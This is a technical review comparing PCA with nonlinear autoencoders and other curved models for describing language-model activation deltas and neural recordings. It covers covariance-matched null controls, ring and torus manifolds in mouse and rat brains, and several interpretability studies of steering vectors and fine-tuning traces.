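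Deltas can also overlap without any paraphrasing. Two successive token deltas in one text, h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂, share h₂. The noise in h₂ enters the two deltas with opposite signs, so they are correlated even if the three activations have independent noise. Many deltas also share activations when a dataset takes all pairwise differences among a small set. For example, 100 activations give 4,950 pairs but only 100 independent observations.

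### The covariance-matched null

Running the same comparison on artificial data without curvature shows how much of the autoencoder's gain over PCA does not depend on curvature. A covariance-matched null is a Gaussian dataset with the same mean μ and covariance C as the deltas. Each sample is μ + C^(1/2)g, where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The artificial data are split, and PCA and the autoencoder are trained on them, exactly as with the real deltas.

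PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so apart from sampling error it scores the same on both datasets. *PCA-Boosted Autoencoders for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction in Low Data Regimes* makes the related point that PCA can't distinguish nonlinear structure from a lack of structure. With one component, PCA explains 50 per cent of the variance for both a unit circle and a round Gaussian cloud. The autoencoder's scores on the two datasets can differ, and any difference has to come from something other than the covariance.

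In the noisy circle example, the autoencoder explains 50 per cent of the variance and PCA explains 25 per cent, a gain of 25 points. On Gaussian data with the same covariance, a simple ring explains 40 per cent, a gain of 15 points over PCA. Only the remaining 10 points of the autoencoder's gain therefore depend on structure beyond the covariance.

Theorists use the same control to study what neural networks learn from data. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) trains networks on artificial non-Gaussian inputs and on a "Gaussian clone" with the same covariance. The representations from the non-Gaussian inputs perform better, so the networks must be using more than the covariance.

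Abrahao used the null to check claims about clusters in language model activations. Some earlier measurements, including Abrahao's own, had found that clusters were hundreds of times better separated than randomly shuffled groups. Gaussian clouds with the same covariance and no linguistic content reproduced those separations to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. Abrahao calls the null deliberately strict, because real categories create some of the variance that the Gaussian data inherit, and treats the remaining factor as a lower bound on learned structure. The null is strict for curves too, because the Gaussian data keep the plane in which the circle lies and lose only its empty centre.

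Beating the null shows that the deltas aren't Gaussian, but not that they lie on a curve. For example, the three clusters at the corners of a triangle have the same kind of covariance as the round cloud, and an autoencoder scores nearly 100 per cent on them, compared with 79 per cent on the null. Detecting this case requires comparing the autoencoder with a model made of clusters.

The null may also match the real deltas poorly when there are fewer deltas than dimensions. The largest eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from few samples are usually too large, so the artificial data may be easier to compress than the real deltas. A simple safeguard is to compare PCA's held-out scores on the real and artificial data before looking at the autoencoder, since different scores mean the null doesn't match.

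### Curves that the comparison misses

An autoencoder can also fail to beat PCA on data that lie on a curve, often because of poor training. Pottier and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on a helix, a curve that a one-number code can represent exactly. A network with a linear encoder and a nonlinear decoder reconstructed it almost perfectly. A fully nonlinear network had nearly 150 times the error, although a nonlinear encoder can imitate a linear one. On a dataset of bending beams, lengthening the code from one number to two raised the nonlinear autoencoder's error from 12.5 to 14.9, on a scale where the worst model scores 1,000. A longer code can't make the best possible error worse, so the second network had not found its best solution.

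The choice of k can also hide an autoencoder's advantage on curved data. For example, deltas might vary along a straight direction with variance 10 and also lie on a unit circle in two further dimensions. At k = 1, both methods will probably encode the straight direction and explain 91 per cent of the variance. At k = 2, PCA reaches 95 per cent, while an autoencoder can reach 100. At k = 3, PCA is exact. An experiment at k = 1 or k = 3 alone would show no advantage.

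Reconstruction error can also miss structure that an autoencoder has found, such as the hidden direction in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, by Mendes, Bardone and colleagues. Each vector in their data is Gaussian noise plus λ times a direction u and ν times the hidden direction v. In the main example, λ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and ν is √2 when λ is further than 0.67 from zero and −√2 otherwise. λ therefore determines ν, but the two are uncorrelated because λ and −λ give the same ν. A final rescaling shrinks the data along v until the variance there equals that of pure noise. PCA finds u because there is extra variance along it, but it cannot find v.

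The autoencoder in this model has one hidden unit. It computes x̂ = wσ(w·x), up to scaling, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weight vector w is both encoder and decoder. All its reconstructions lie on the line through w, so no choice of σ can give a lower squared error than the best linear autoencoder. Mendes and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the linear version had lower loss on both training and test data.

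With suitable functions σ, the trained w nonetheless pointed partly along both u and v. The paper then labels new vectors by the sign of their component along v and uses w to predict the labels. The linear autoencoder's predictions were no better than chance, while the nonlinear ones had a substantially lower error. Among the nonlinear autoencoders, too, the one with the lower test loss could make worse predictions. ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, gave a higher loss than the similar function ELU but better predictions once there were enough samples.

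In this example, the network found v when σ was ReLU but not when it was tanh, an S-shaped function. The theory predicts the reverse when the dependence of ν on λ first shows up in the average of λ³ν instead of λ²ν. A researcher who tries only one of these functions could easily miss the structure.

The decoder here is straight by design, so this isn't a case of a curved autoencoder losing to PCA. A vector's position along u helps predict its position along v, and a curved decoder could use that dependence to reduce the error.

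### A fair test

A quick first step is to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the deltas. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) applies the Two-NN estimator to paired-prompt deltas, using only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data evenly cover a surface of dimension m, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability 1/xᵐ, so ratios close to 1 indicate many dimensions. An autoencoder could improve on PCA if the estimate is far below the number of components that PCA needs. But the estimate is sensitive to noise, which dominates at short distances and raises it, and to near-duplicates, which lower it by making r₁ tiny.

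The comparison itself could then go as follows.

1. Split the data by source prompt, so that all paraphrases of a prompt, and all deltas that share an activation, fall on the same side. For deltas between successive tokens, this means keeping whole texts together. Use a third portion of the data to choose the network size and when to stop training, and leave the test set alone until the end.

2. Give PCA and the autoencoder the same k, and repeat the comparison over a range of k, from one number up to the point where PCA stops improving on held-out data. Compute explained variance from the reconstruction errors for both, using the training mean.

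3. Train a linear autoencoder with the same optimiser, data and number of steps. It should match PCA. If it falls short, the training procedure is faulty and the nonlinear score is probably too low as well. A network with a linear encoder and a nonlinear decoder, like the one that succeeded on the helix, is a useful addition because it is easier to train than a fully nonlinear one.

4. Run everything again on several covariance-matched Gaussian datasets. The quantity to compare is the autoencoder's gain over PCA on the real deltas minus its gain on the artificial ones, and the spread across the artificial datasets indicates how large a difference could arise by chance.

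5. Fit a mixture of clusters. This model stores which cluster a delta belongs to and, if k allows, its position along a few straight directions within that cluster. Counting the cluster label as one of the k numbers keeps the comparison fair. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a model of this kind, with Gaussian regions, to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In its steering examples, moving towards a region's centre brings out a broad topic, and moving along the region's own directions often brings out a narrower one.

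6. Train each network from several random starting points and report the spread as well as the best run on the validation data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that gradient-based training of nonlinear autoencoders generally finds only local minima. One of the starting points can be the PCA solution, so that at least one run begins level with PCA.

7. Count the extra components PCA needs to match the autoencoder's error.

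The cluster comparison needs interpretation because enough clusters can approximate any curve. Seven evenly spaced clusters explain 93 per cent of the variance of a noise-free circle from the cluster label alone. Varying the number of clusters helps to distinguish a curve from real clusters. On a circle, the remaining error falls steadily, by roughly a factor of four each time the number of clusters doubles. If the data consist of seven real clusters, the error drops sharply up to seven and then changes little. Noise limits this test because it makes the error eventually level off in both cases.

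The number of extra components PCA needs to match an autoencoder is a better summary than the gap in explained variance, because noise in other directions shrinks the gap. An autoencoder with one number beats PCA by 50 percentage points on the clean circle and by 25 on the noisy one, but PCA needs one extra component to match it in both cases. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Pottier and colleagues found that a linear model needed between 16 and 32 numbers to match a nonlinear autoencoder with eight. The count should be compared with the same null as the gap, since PCA also needs a second component to match a ring drawn through a round Gaussian cloud.

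## Linear and nonlinear models of brain recordings

Neuroscientists also have to choose between flat and curved models. When they record N neurons at once, they count each neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) in short windows of time, so each window gives a list of N numbers. These lists are analogous to a language model's activations, but each coordinate has a meaning, because it is the firing rate of a particular neuron. A firing rate can't be negative and is often high only in a narrow range of situations.

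Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the intrinsic dimension of brain recordings from their embedding dimension. The embedding dimension is the number of principal components needed to capture a fixed share of the variance, commonly 80 per cent. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the neurons carry, and that the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it.

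### How tuning curves bend the data

A tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against some quantity, such as the direction an animal's head is facing. Many tuning curves are bell-shaped, with a peak at the neuron's preferred value. Suppose eight neurons prefer eight evenly spaced directions, and their tuning is so narrow that only one neuron fires at each of those headings. The eight activity vectors are then perpendicular. After centring, they vary equally in seven dimensions, so PCA loses a seventh of the variance for every component it leaves out, even though a single number, the heading, determines the neurons' activity.

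Very broad tuning has the opposite effect. If each neuron fires at a rate of 1 + cos(θ − α), where θ is the heading and α is the neuron's preferred direction, every rate is a constant plus a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. The activity traces a flat circle, so two components reconstruct it exactly.

De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, analyze the cases between these extremes. They assume Gaussian tuning curves with evenly spaced peaks and a width σ, measured as a fraction of a full turn, so the covariance between two neurons depends only on the distance between their preferred directions. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are waves that rise and fall p times around the ring of neurons, with one sine and one cosine for each whole number p. The variance along each wave is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²). A narrow bump contains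 many high-frequency waves, so narrow tuning spreads the variance over many components.

With a width of 72 degrees (σ = 0.2), the first sine and cosine pair explains 99 per cent of the variance, so the ring lies almost in a plane. With a width of 27 degrees (σ = 0.075), the first three pairs explain 58, 30 and 10 per cent, so passing 95 per cent takes six components. In general, reaching 95 per cent takes about 0.44/σ components, or 44 for a width of 3.6 degrees. The intrinsic dimension is 1 at every width, and an autoencoder could in principle encode the ring with two numbers.

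These counts assume unlimited data and no noise, so more recordings wouldn't lower them. Rotating the space wouldn't change them either, so the same argument applies to a system whose individual coordinates have no meaning, provided it represents a quantity with overlapping bumps of this kind.

The number of components grows much faster when each neuron responds to a combination of variables. A place cell, for example, fires only when an animal is at a particular position along both the length and the width of the floor. Every wave for one variable then combines with every wave for the other, so the counts roughly multiply. A code that needs seven components for one variable needs about 49 for two and 343 for three. For eight variables with broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri calculate that capturing 95 per cent of the variance takes more than 600,000 components. If separate groups of neurons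 handled independent variables, the counts would only add.

PCA therefore overestimates the dimension more in some brain regions than in others. De and Chaudhuri expect a modest error for head-direction cells, which are broadly tuned, and a much larger one for place cells, some of which respond in less than 1 per cent of a large enclosure.

### The ring and the torus

The head-direction system is the clearest example of curved structure in brain recordings. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe an experiment on mice in which the activity of head-direction cells in part of the thalamus lay on a ring. The ring's intrinsic dimension was 1, but it was twisted like an elastic band, so its embedding dimension was much larger.

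The researchers recorded from seven mice as they foraged, and counted spikes in windows of about a tenth of a second. They looked for a loop in the data using persistent homology. This method places a ball around every data point, grows all the balls together, and measures how long each hole in the combined shape lasts before it fills in. One loop lasted far longer than any other. The researchers then fitted a closed curve through the points without using the mice's head direction, and position along the curve closely matched the measured direction. PCA often failed to reveal the loop.

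They also simulated cells that responded only to heading, with independent noise in each cell. The simulated cloud was about as thick as the real one, so the real cloud's thickness was not evidence of a second variable. In one mouse, position on the ring accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariance between neurons.

The ring persisted during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the mice had no visual input to shape it. When the activity strayed from the ring, it tended to move back. This is better evidence that the ring matters to the circuit than its shape alone, although the researchers only observed spontaneous departures and didn't cause any. In non-REM sleep the ring became a cone, with the overall firing rate as a second variable, so the right model for these cells depends on the animal's state.

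*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports the ring in a second region, the postsubiculum, in mice both awake and in REM sleep. It uses Isomap, which estimates distances along the data by adding up the steps between neighbouring points, then draws a map that preserves those distances.

Grid cells provide a two-dimensional case. Each one fires at many places in a room, which form a hexagonal lattice. Because the pattern repeats in two directions, a position within it corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A few dozen cells are enough to reveal a ring, but a torus requires many more. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used silicon probes with many recording sites to record 7,671 neurons in three rats. Among these they identified six modules, groups of grid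 cells that work together, each with 66 to 189 cells.

For each module, Gardner and colleagues reduced the activity to six principal components and applied persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology. A torus should produce one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these features, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 datasets with randomly shifted spike times. The shifts destroy the correlations between cells, so this control is less strict than a covariance-matched null. But a Gaussian cloud would be unlikely to produce a long-lasting cavity, because it is densest in the middle.

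PCA and the nonlinear method serve different purposes in this analysis. The simplest hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves, each of which needs a sine and a cosine, so an ideal grid module spans six dimensions. PCA can find those six dimensions and discard much of the noise outside them, but it can't show that the activity within them has only two degrees of freedom.

In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's position in the open arena did. The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The one module that lacked it in both sleep stages had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect it.

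A later paper, *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, reports the torus in the grid cell activity of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still. The task had only one dimension, so it can't explain the second dimension of the activity. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) combines real data with a simple model and concludes that neural oscillations play a key part in making the torus appear. Shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on the torus or on the hexagonal firing maps.

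### Estimating dimension under noise

Theorists had predicted the ring and the torus before anyone saw them. They have no such prediction for most brain regions, so researchers have to estimate the dimension from the recordings. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) tested common estimators on artificial data of known dimension. They drew six independent signals from firing rates in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them into 96 channels. To make the data nonlinear, they scaled each channel x to lie between 0 and 1 and replaced it with (e^(αx) − 1)/(e^α − 1), where a larger α means a stronger nonlinearity.

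On flat data without noise, every method found roughly six dimensions. On curved data with α = 16, the linear methods overestimated the dimension by more than 400 per cent in the worst case, giving an estimate above 30, while the nonlinear methods stayed close to six. One of the nonlinear methods was Two-NN, the nearest-neighbour estimator that others have applied to paired-prompt deltas.

This bend is extreme, however. At α = 16, the transformation reduces a channel at half its maximum to 0.03 per cent of its maximum. At α = 8, it reduces the same channel to 1.8 per cent. Parallel analysis, a linear method that keeps only the components whose variance is larger than shuffled data would produce, still gave the right answer up to about α = 8. PCA-based estimates can therefore remain accurate despite considerable curvature if the rule for choosing the number of components is sensible.

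Noise removed much of the nonlinear methods' advantage. When Altan and colleagues added noise with 1 per cent of the signal's power to the curved data, Two-NN and a related method overestimated the dimension by about 200 per cent, giving roughly 18 instead of six. When the true dimension was higher, the estimates could be too low instead. Even without noise, one nonlinear method underestimated true dimensions above six, and all the methods failed above about 20. A low estimate from a nonlinear method may therefore mean either that the data are simple or that they are too complex for the method.

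Altan and colleagues also compared PCA with an autoencoder for removing noise. Their "joint autoencoder" splits the 96 channels into two halves and trains one autoencoder on each. The loss includes the two reconstruction errors and the difference between the two codes. Signals that both halves share can pass through the codes, while noise that is independent in each channel makes the codes differ.

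PCA and the autoencoder both removed noise well from flat data, though PCA did slightly better at the higher noise levels. The autoencoder recovered the clean signals significantly better when the data were curved. Even after this denoising, the estimated dimension was still about twice the true one when the noise had 20 per cent of the signal's power.

In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) suggest that unreliable estimators contribute to the conflicting reports of high- and low-dimensional activity in real brain recordings. They propose a more robust estimator based on local neighbourhoods.

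### Motor cortex and the case for linear models

Linear models have been most successful in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes PCA and related linear methods as key to finding low-dimensional structure there. In *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex*, two to four dimensions were enough for a single task.

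Researchers smooth the spikes over time before running PCA, which can produce such low counts by limiting how many independent patterns a short recording can contain. (Smoothness can also create curved shapes in a PCA plot by itself.) In the primate study, one walking cycle lasted 942 milliseconds and the smoothing filter was 128 milliseconds wide, so the analysis could have found at most about 7.4 dimensions. The measured counts were well below this limit, and halving the filter's width hardly changed them.

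*Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour* (Fortunato, 2022) challenged the view that neural activity lies on flat manifolds. It hypothesised that curved manifolds should fit better because neurons respond nonlinearly and their thousands of recurrent connections may amplify this nonlinearity. It concluded that the manifolds are curved. The curvature differed between brain regions with different architectures and was more evident in complex tasks that needed more varied activity. In simulated networks, the curvature of a circuit's activity was also related to the circuit's connections.

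We would expect this dependence on the task if brain activity during simple tasks covers only a small part of a curved surface, since a small part is nearly flat. De and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that PCA may work well on many datasets because the tasks are simple. If so, the number of components needed should rise rapidly as tasks become more varied.

Recordings from freely flying bats are consistent with this prediction. *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports a dimension several times higher than earlier work found in constrained tasks. But a high dimension alone doesn't show that the activity is curved. Flight may involve more independent variables than reaching for a target, in which case a nonlinear model would need a longer code too.

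De and Chaudhuri also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the task. Their argument about narrow tuning applies most naturally to regions that represent sensations or places. If the motor cortex instead generates patterns that change over time, the need to keep activity smooth and controllable might confine those patterns to a few linear dimensions.

Linear models have practical advantages even where the activity is curved, such as needing less data. Altan and colleagues cite a rule that correlation dimension, the basis of many nonlinear estimators, needs on the order of 10^(d/2) samples for data of intrinsic dimension d. At 20 samples per second, this would require less than a minute of recording for six dimensions, about 80 minutes for ten, and 16 years for 20.

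Linear subspaces can also remain useful across tasks and over time. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) found that one low-dimensional description applies across different movements. The review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* reports that rotating patterns of motor-cortex activity stay stable over long periods. This stability matters for prosthetic devices, because a decoder that converts brain activity into movement is of little use if it has to be rebuilt every day.

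A compromise is to use several linear models, each for a different part of the data. *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity* applies this approach to recordings from monkeys performing several tasks. The decoder's predictions were poor for behaviour outside the three identified types, partly because the muscle signals were weak and partly because this behaviour was more varied and so more likely to differ from what the decoder had learned. Curved models have the same difficulty when they extrapolate.

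Altan and colleagues point to studies in which nonlinear decoders predicted movement from motor-cortex activity better than linear ones, and take this as a sign that the manifold may be curved. The inference is uncertain, because a nonlinear decoder can also predict better when the activity lies on a flat manifold but the muscles respond to it nonlinearly.

The success of a linear decoder is equally hard to interpret. Jazayeri and Ostojic see no prior reason to assume that the brain reads its own activity with linear decoders, especially in regions between the senses and the muscles. They also think direct evidence is still lacking for the popular proposal that the brain keeps different kinds of information in perpendicular subspaces so that linear readouts don't interfere with one another.

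## Autoencoders, PCA and curvature measured on language model activations

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, applied the neuroscientists' approach to a language model. They trained a bottleneck autoencoder with a two-number code on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. For each Wikipedia text, they recorded the stream at the last token, once before the attention part and once before the feedforward part of each layer, which gave 64 vectors. The training set had 85,000 of these 64-vector groups (5.4 million vectors), and the test set had another 15,000.

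The autoencoder narrows by a constant ratio from 4,096 numbers to two. In the version whose results the paper shows, which has ten layers, each layer is about 43 per cent as wide as the one before. Every layer except the last in the encoder and the last in the decoder applies a matrix, rescales the result to a standard mean and variance, and replaces negative values with zero. Those two last layers apply only the matrix. The layers on either side of the bottleneck have only about five units, whereas Kramer's design makes them wide, and this limits how freely the decoder can bend its surface.

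After training, Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the codes of 1,000 test texts at each of the 64 depths and joined the averages in order. The path curves at first and then straightens, with longer and longer steps between successive depths.

Relabelling the code can turn a straight path into a curved one without changing the reconstructions, so a bend in the code doesn't show that the activations follow a bent path. PCA is better suited to this question because its projection is linear and can't bend a straight line. Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted the paths on the first two principal components and describe them as curving before they straighten out, so the average activation probably does follow a bent path through the layers. But we can learn little from this path of averages about whether the thousands of activations at any one layer lie on a curved surface.

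The autoencoder's explained variance on the test set jumps after the early layers and then rises slowly. This could be partly because activation vectors get longer with depth and the loss sums the squared errors from all depths without rescaling them. A 10 per cent error on a vector of length 100 adds 100 times as much to the loss as a 10 per cent error on a vector of length 10, so training gives more weight to the late layers. A flat model also seems to fit late activations better, because they need fewer principal components to reach the same explained variance.

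These results don't show whether the autoencoder beats PCA, because its layer-by-layer scores use a code of two numbers while PCA's use 100 components. A comparison at equal code length would need two principal components, which Fernando and Guitchounts had already computed. Fitting both methods separately at each layer would also help, because a model fitted to all 64 depths at once may use much of its short code to record the depth.

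### Vector length and outlier coordinates

Both PCA and autoencoders trained on squared error give more weight to long vectors and large coordinates. In an extreme case, one of 4,096 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others each have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate has a variance of 10,000, compared with 4,095 for the rest combined, so the first principal component explains 71 per cent of the variance but represents only that coordinate.

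A few unusual tokens can have the same effect. If one activation in 500 is an outlier, and all the outliers are in the same place, 100 times as far from the mean of the other activations as those activations typically are, then the line from that mean to the outliers accounts for 95 per cent of the variance. PCA and the autoencoder would both score very well without capturing anything about the other activations.

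Coordinates with high variance can also hide a curve. For example, if points lie on a unit circle in two coordinates and have a third, independent Gaussian coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, one-component PCA explains 99 per cent of the variance by recording the third coordinate. An autoencoder with a one-number code will probably do the same, because the circle accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance.

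The usual remedies are to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation or each vector by its length. The first gives all three coordinates the same variance. One-component PCA then explains 33 per cent of the variance, while an autoencoder that stores the angle on the circle explains 67 per cent. The second doesn't solve the problem, because the third coordinate determines most of the length. Most vectors end up near one of two opposite points, and the first principal component still explains 88 per cent of the variance. A researcher could mistake these two groups for real clusters.

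Dividing vectors by their length can also create a curve. For example, the points (1, t), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1, lie on a straight line, and one principal component explains all their variance. After each point is divided by its length, the points lie on a quarter of a circle, and the same component explains 96 per cent of the variance.

In other cases, dividing by length reveals a curve that was already there. Suppose the activations for a concept lie on a circle that shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes less intense, as in Olah's account of linear representations. Activations of every intensity fill a disc, and dividing each activation's component in that plane by the component's length leaves only the circle. Dividing the whole activation by its length won't recover the circle if most of that length comes from other concepts.

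Standardising coordinates gives those that contain only noise as much weight as the rest. Its effect also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. A rotation could spread one outlier coordinate over thousands of coordinates, and standardising would then no longer remove it.

Explained variance is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers scaled the data. If they compare the real data with artificial data that has the same covariance, they should scale both the same way. For example, if the real vectors all have length one, the artificial ones should too. Otherwise, an autoencoder could do better on the real data just by learning that those vectors lie on a sphere.

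### What researchers have measured on deltas

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures how far the deltas from paired prompts scatter around their mean. It defines directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between each delta and the steering vector made from them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and pushed the output the wrong way less often.

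Agreement also shows how much variance is left for PCA or an autoencoder to explain. If every delta has length one and the agreement is c, the mean delta has length c. The mean then accounts for c² of the average squared length, and the remaining 1 − c² is variance around the mean. With an agreement of 0.5, that variance is three quarters of the average squared length.

That scatter could come from a curve. If each delta is a fixed step around a circle, the deltas point in every direction and cancel out, so their agreement is close to zero even though a single number describes each one. Independent noise or a mixture of answer formats would also lower the agreement. A low value therefore shows that a single steering vector describes the deltas badly, but not what would describe them better.

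The same paper finds that the lengths of the deltas have a roughly symmetric distribution with a single peak in every dataset. It concludes that inconsistent direction, more than inconsistent length, makes steering unreliable. The distribution of lengths is weak evidence about shape, because the lengths of random Gaussian vectors with 4,096 entries also form a narrow, symmetric peak, with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of the mean. Deltas arranged in a circle with a little noise would give a single peak as well.

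*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots activations projected onto the line through the means of the positive and negative examples. The plot shows how well the steering direction separates the two groups, but it can't reveal a curve, because the projection discards everything perpendicular to the line.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the mean of fine-tuning deltas in more detail. They took 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, and ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They then averaged the deltas at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens.

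Adding the mean delta to the activations during generation made the fine-tuned model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. The researchers also inserted the mean delta into a simple prompt and recorded the model's top-ranked next tokens. At the best position, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. Given the generated text, these tokens and five further prompts to the models, an agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without the text and tokens, it did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 prompts.

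Minder and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions depend on this shared shift. They replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the mean delta with the original model's component and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them, which supports their view that the shift is a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect.

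When comparing PCA with an autoencoder, the mean delta is like the constant shift discussed earlier, and centring removes it. Narrowly fine-tuned models may also be a misleading source of test data, because their deltas may be more uniform than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data weakened the shift substantially, and broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

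None of these measurements shows whether an autoencoder reconstructs deltas better than PCA with the same code length.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Other methods look for structure in the activations without compressing them to a few numbers. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use a variant in which each number in the code is (l · x)(r · x), where x is the activation and l and r are learned vectors.

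Products can describe curves. If l and r both pick out the first coordinate, the code number is x₁². Adding a second code number equal to x₂² gives x₁² + x₂², which is constant on a circle. Larger combinations can describe ellipses, cones and other shapes defined by quadratic equations.

The autoencoder's decoder is linear, but it reconstructs the products of all pairs of entries in an activation instead of the activation itself. Dooms and Gauderis trained the autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Each activation has 1,024 entries, so there are more than a million products, but as in kernel PCA, they can compute the error without writing the products out. They can use this method to look for curves. However, the autoencoder encodes each activation as 16,384 numbers, 16 times as many as the activation itself has, so the method can't show that a curved model is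 more compact than PCA.

To find candidate curves, Dooms and Gauderis looked for groups of code numbers that work together during reconstruction. They combined the ten strongest members of each group into one quadratic function and used its eigenvectors to choose three directions in activation space. They took the 64,000 activations, out of 256,000, to which the group responded most strongly and projected them onto these directions. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle in one plot, and different senses of "new" formed a triangle in another.

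Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups by eye. Most concepts looked linear, with one or a few directions sticking out of a large cloud, but roughly half the groups showed some additional nonlinear structure. They argue that any visible structure must be present in the original activations, because the projection is linear.

However, their selection of activations isn't linear. If we take a round Gaussian cloud in a plane and keep the quarter of the points farthest from its centre, we get a ring around an empty disc with a radius of 1.67 standard deviations, although the original cloud has no hole. Running the same procedure on covariance-matched Gaussian data would show how many groups look curved for this reason. The effect may be small in their plots, which also contain many points with responses near zero.

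The method is at least consistent between training runs. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting points were more than 99 per cent similar on a measure that compares their complete reconstruction functions.

### Mixtures of flat regions

A curved surface can also be approximated by many small flat pieces. For example, eight straight segments can follow a unit circle so closely that only 0.05 per cent of the variance remains. *From Directions to Regions* uses a mixture of factor analysers, which describes an activation in region j as

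x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + ε.

Here μⱼ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wⱼ are its directions, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise that is independent across coordinates. The paper trains mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on 100 million activations. Training fits the regions and their directions together by maximising the probability of the data.

The mixture encodes each activation in a short code, a region label and ten numbers, but the model needs many more parameters than PCA. For activations with 4,096 numbers, 32,000 regions need about 1.4 billion numbers for their centres and directions, while PCA with ten components needs about 45,000, including the mean. Comparing the two only at equal code length would ignore this difference and strongly favour the mixture.

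If concepts lie on curved surfaces that span more than one region, neighbouring regions should have related meanings. The paper compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In 61 per cent of cases at least one neighbour shared the region's theme, and in 20 per cent all three did. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a wider neighbourhood of emotions. The paper presents such neighbourhoods as evidence of complex, nonlinear concepts. They could also be groups of related clusters with few activations between them.

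The paper compares the mixture with PCA on a benchmark that tests whether editing part of an activation changes one piece of information, such as the continent a city is in. The mixture scored higher on seven of eight tasks, including the continent task in Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 85.7 and PCA scored 70.0. PCA scored higher on the remaining task, a multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1-8B, with 74.3 against 70.5.

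In a further test on Gemma, edits could use only the region centres. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, so knowing an activation's region was enough for these facts. The multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39, so the position within a region matters for that task. None of these scores measures reconstruction error.

### A diffusion model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models. They made no assumption about flat pieces or quadratic surfaces. During training, they mixed a real activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learned to predict ε − z₀. To generate a new activation, the network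 starts from pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the direction it predicts.

The Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones is ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two sets and C₁ and C₂ are their covariances. For the smaller Llama model, the distance was 0.53 for activations from the best diffusion model and 1.99 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22, which is the lowest one could expect with this many samples.

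This distance depends only on the mean and covariance. Gaussian data with the right mean and covariance has no curvature, yet it should score close to 0.22, better than the diffusion model, so the score is not evidence of curvature. Luo and colleagues also show that real and generated activations look alike on the first two principal components, but this comparison covers only two dimensions out of thousands.

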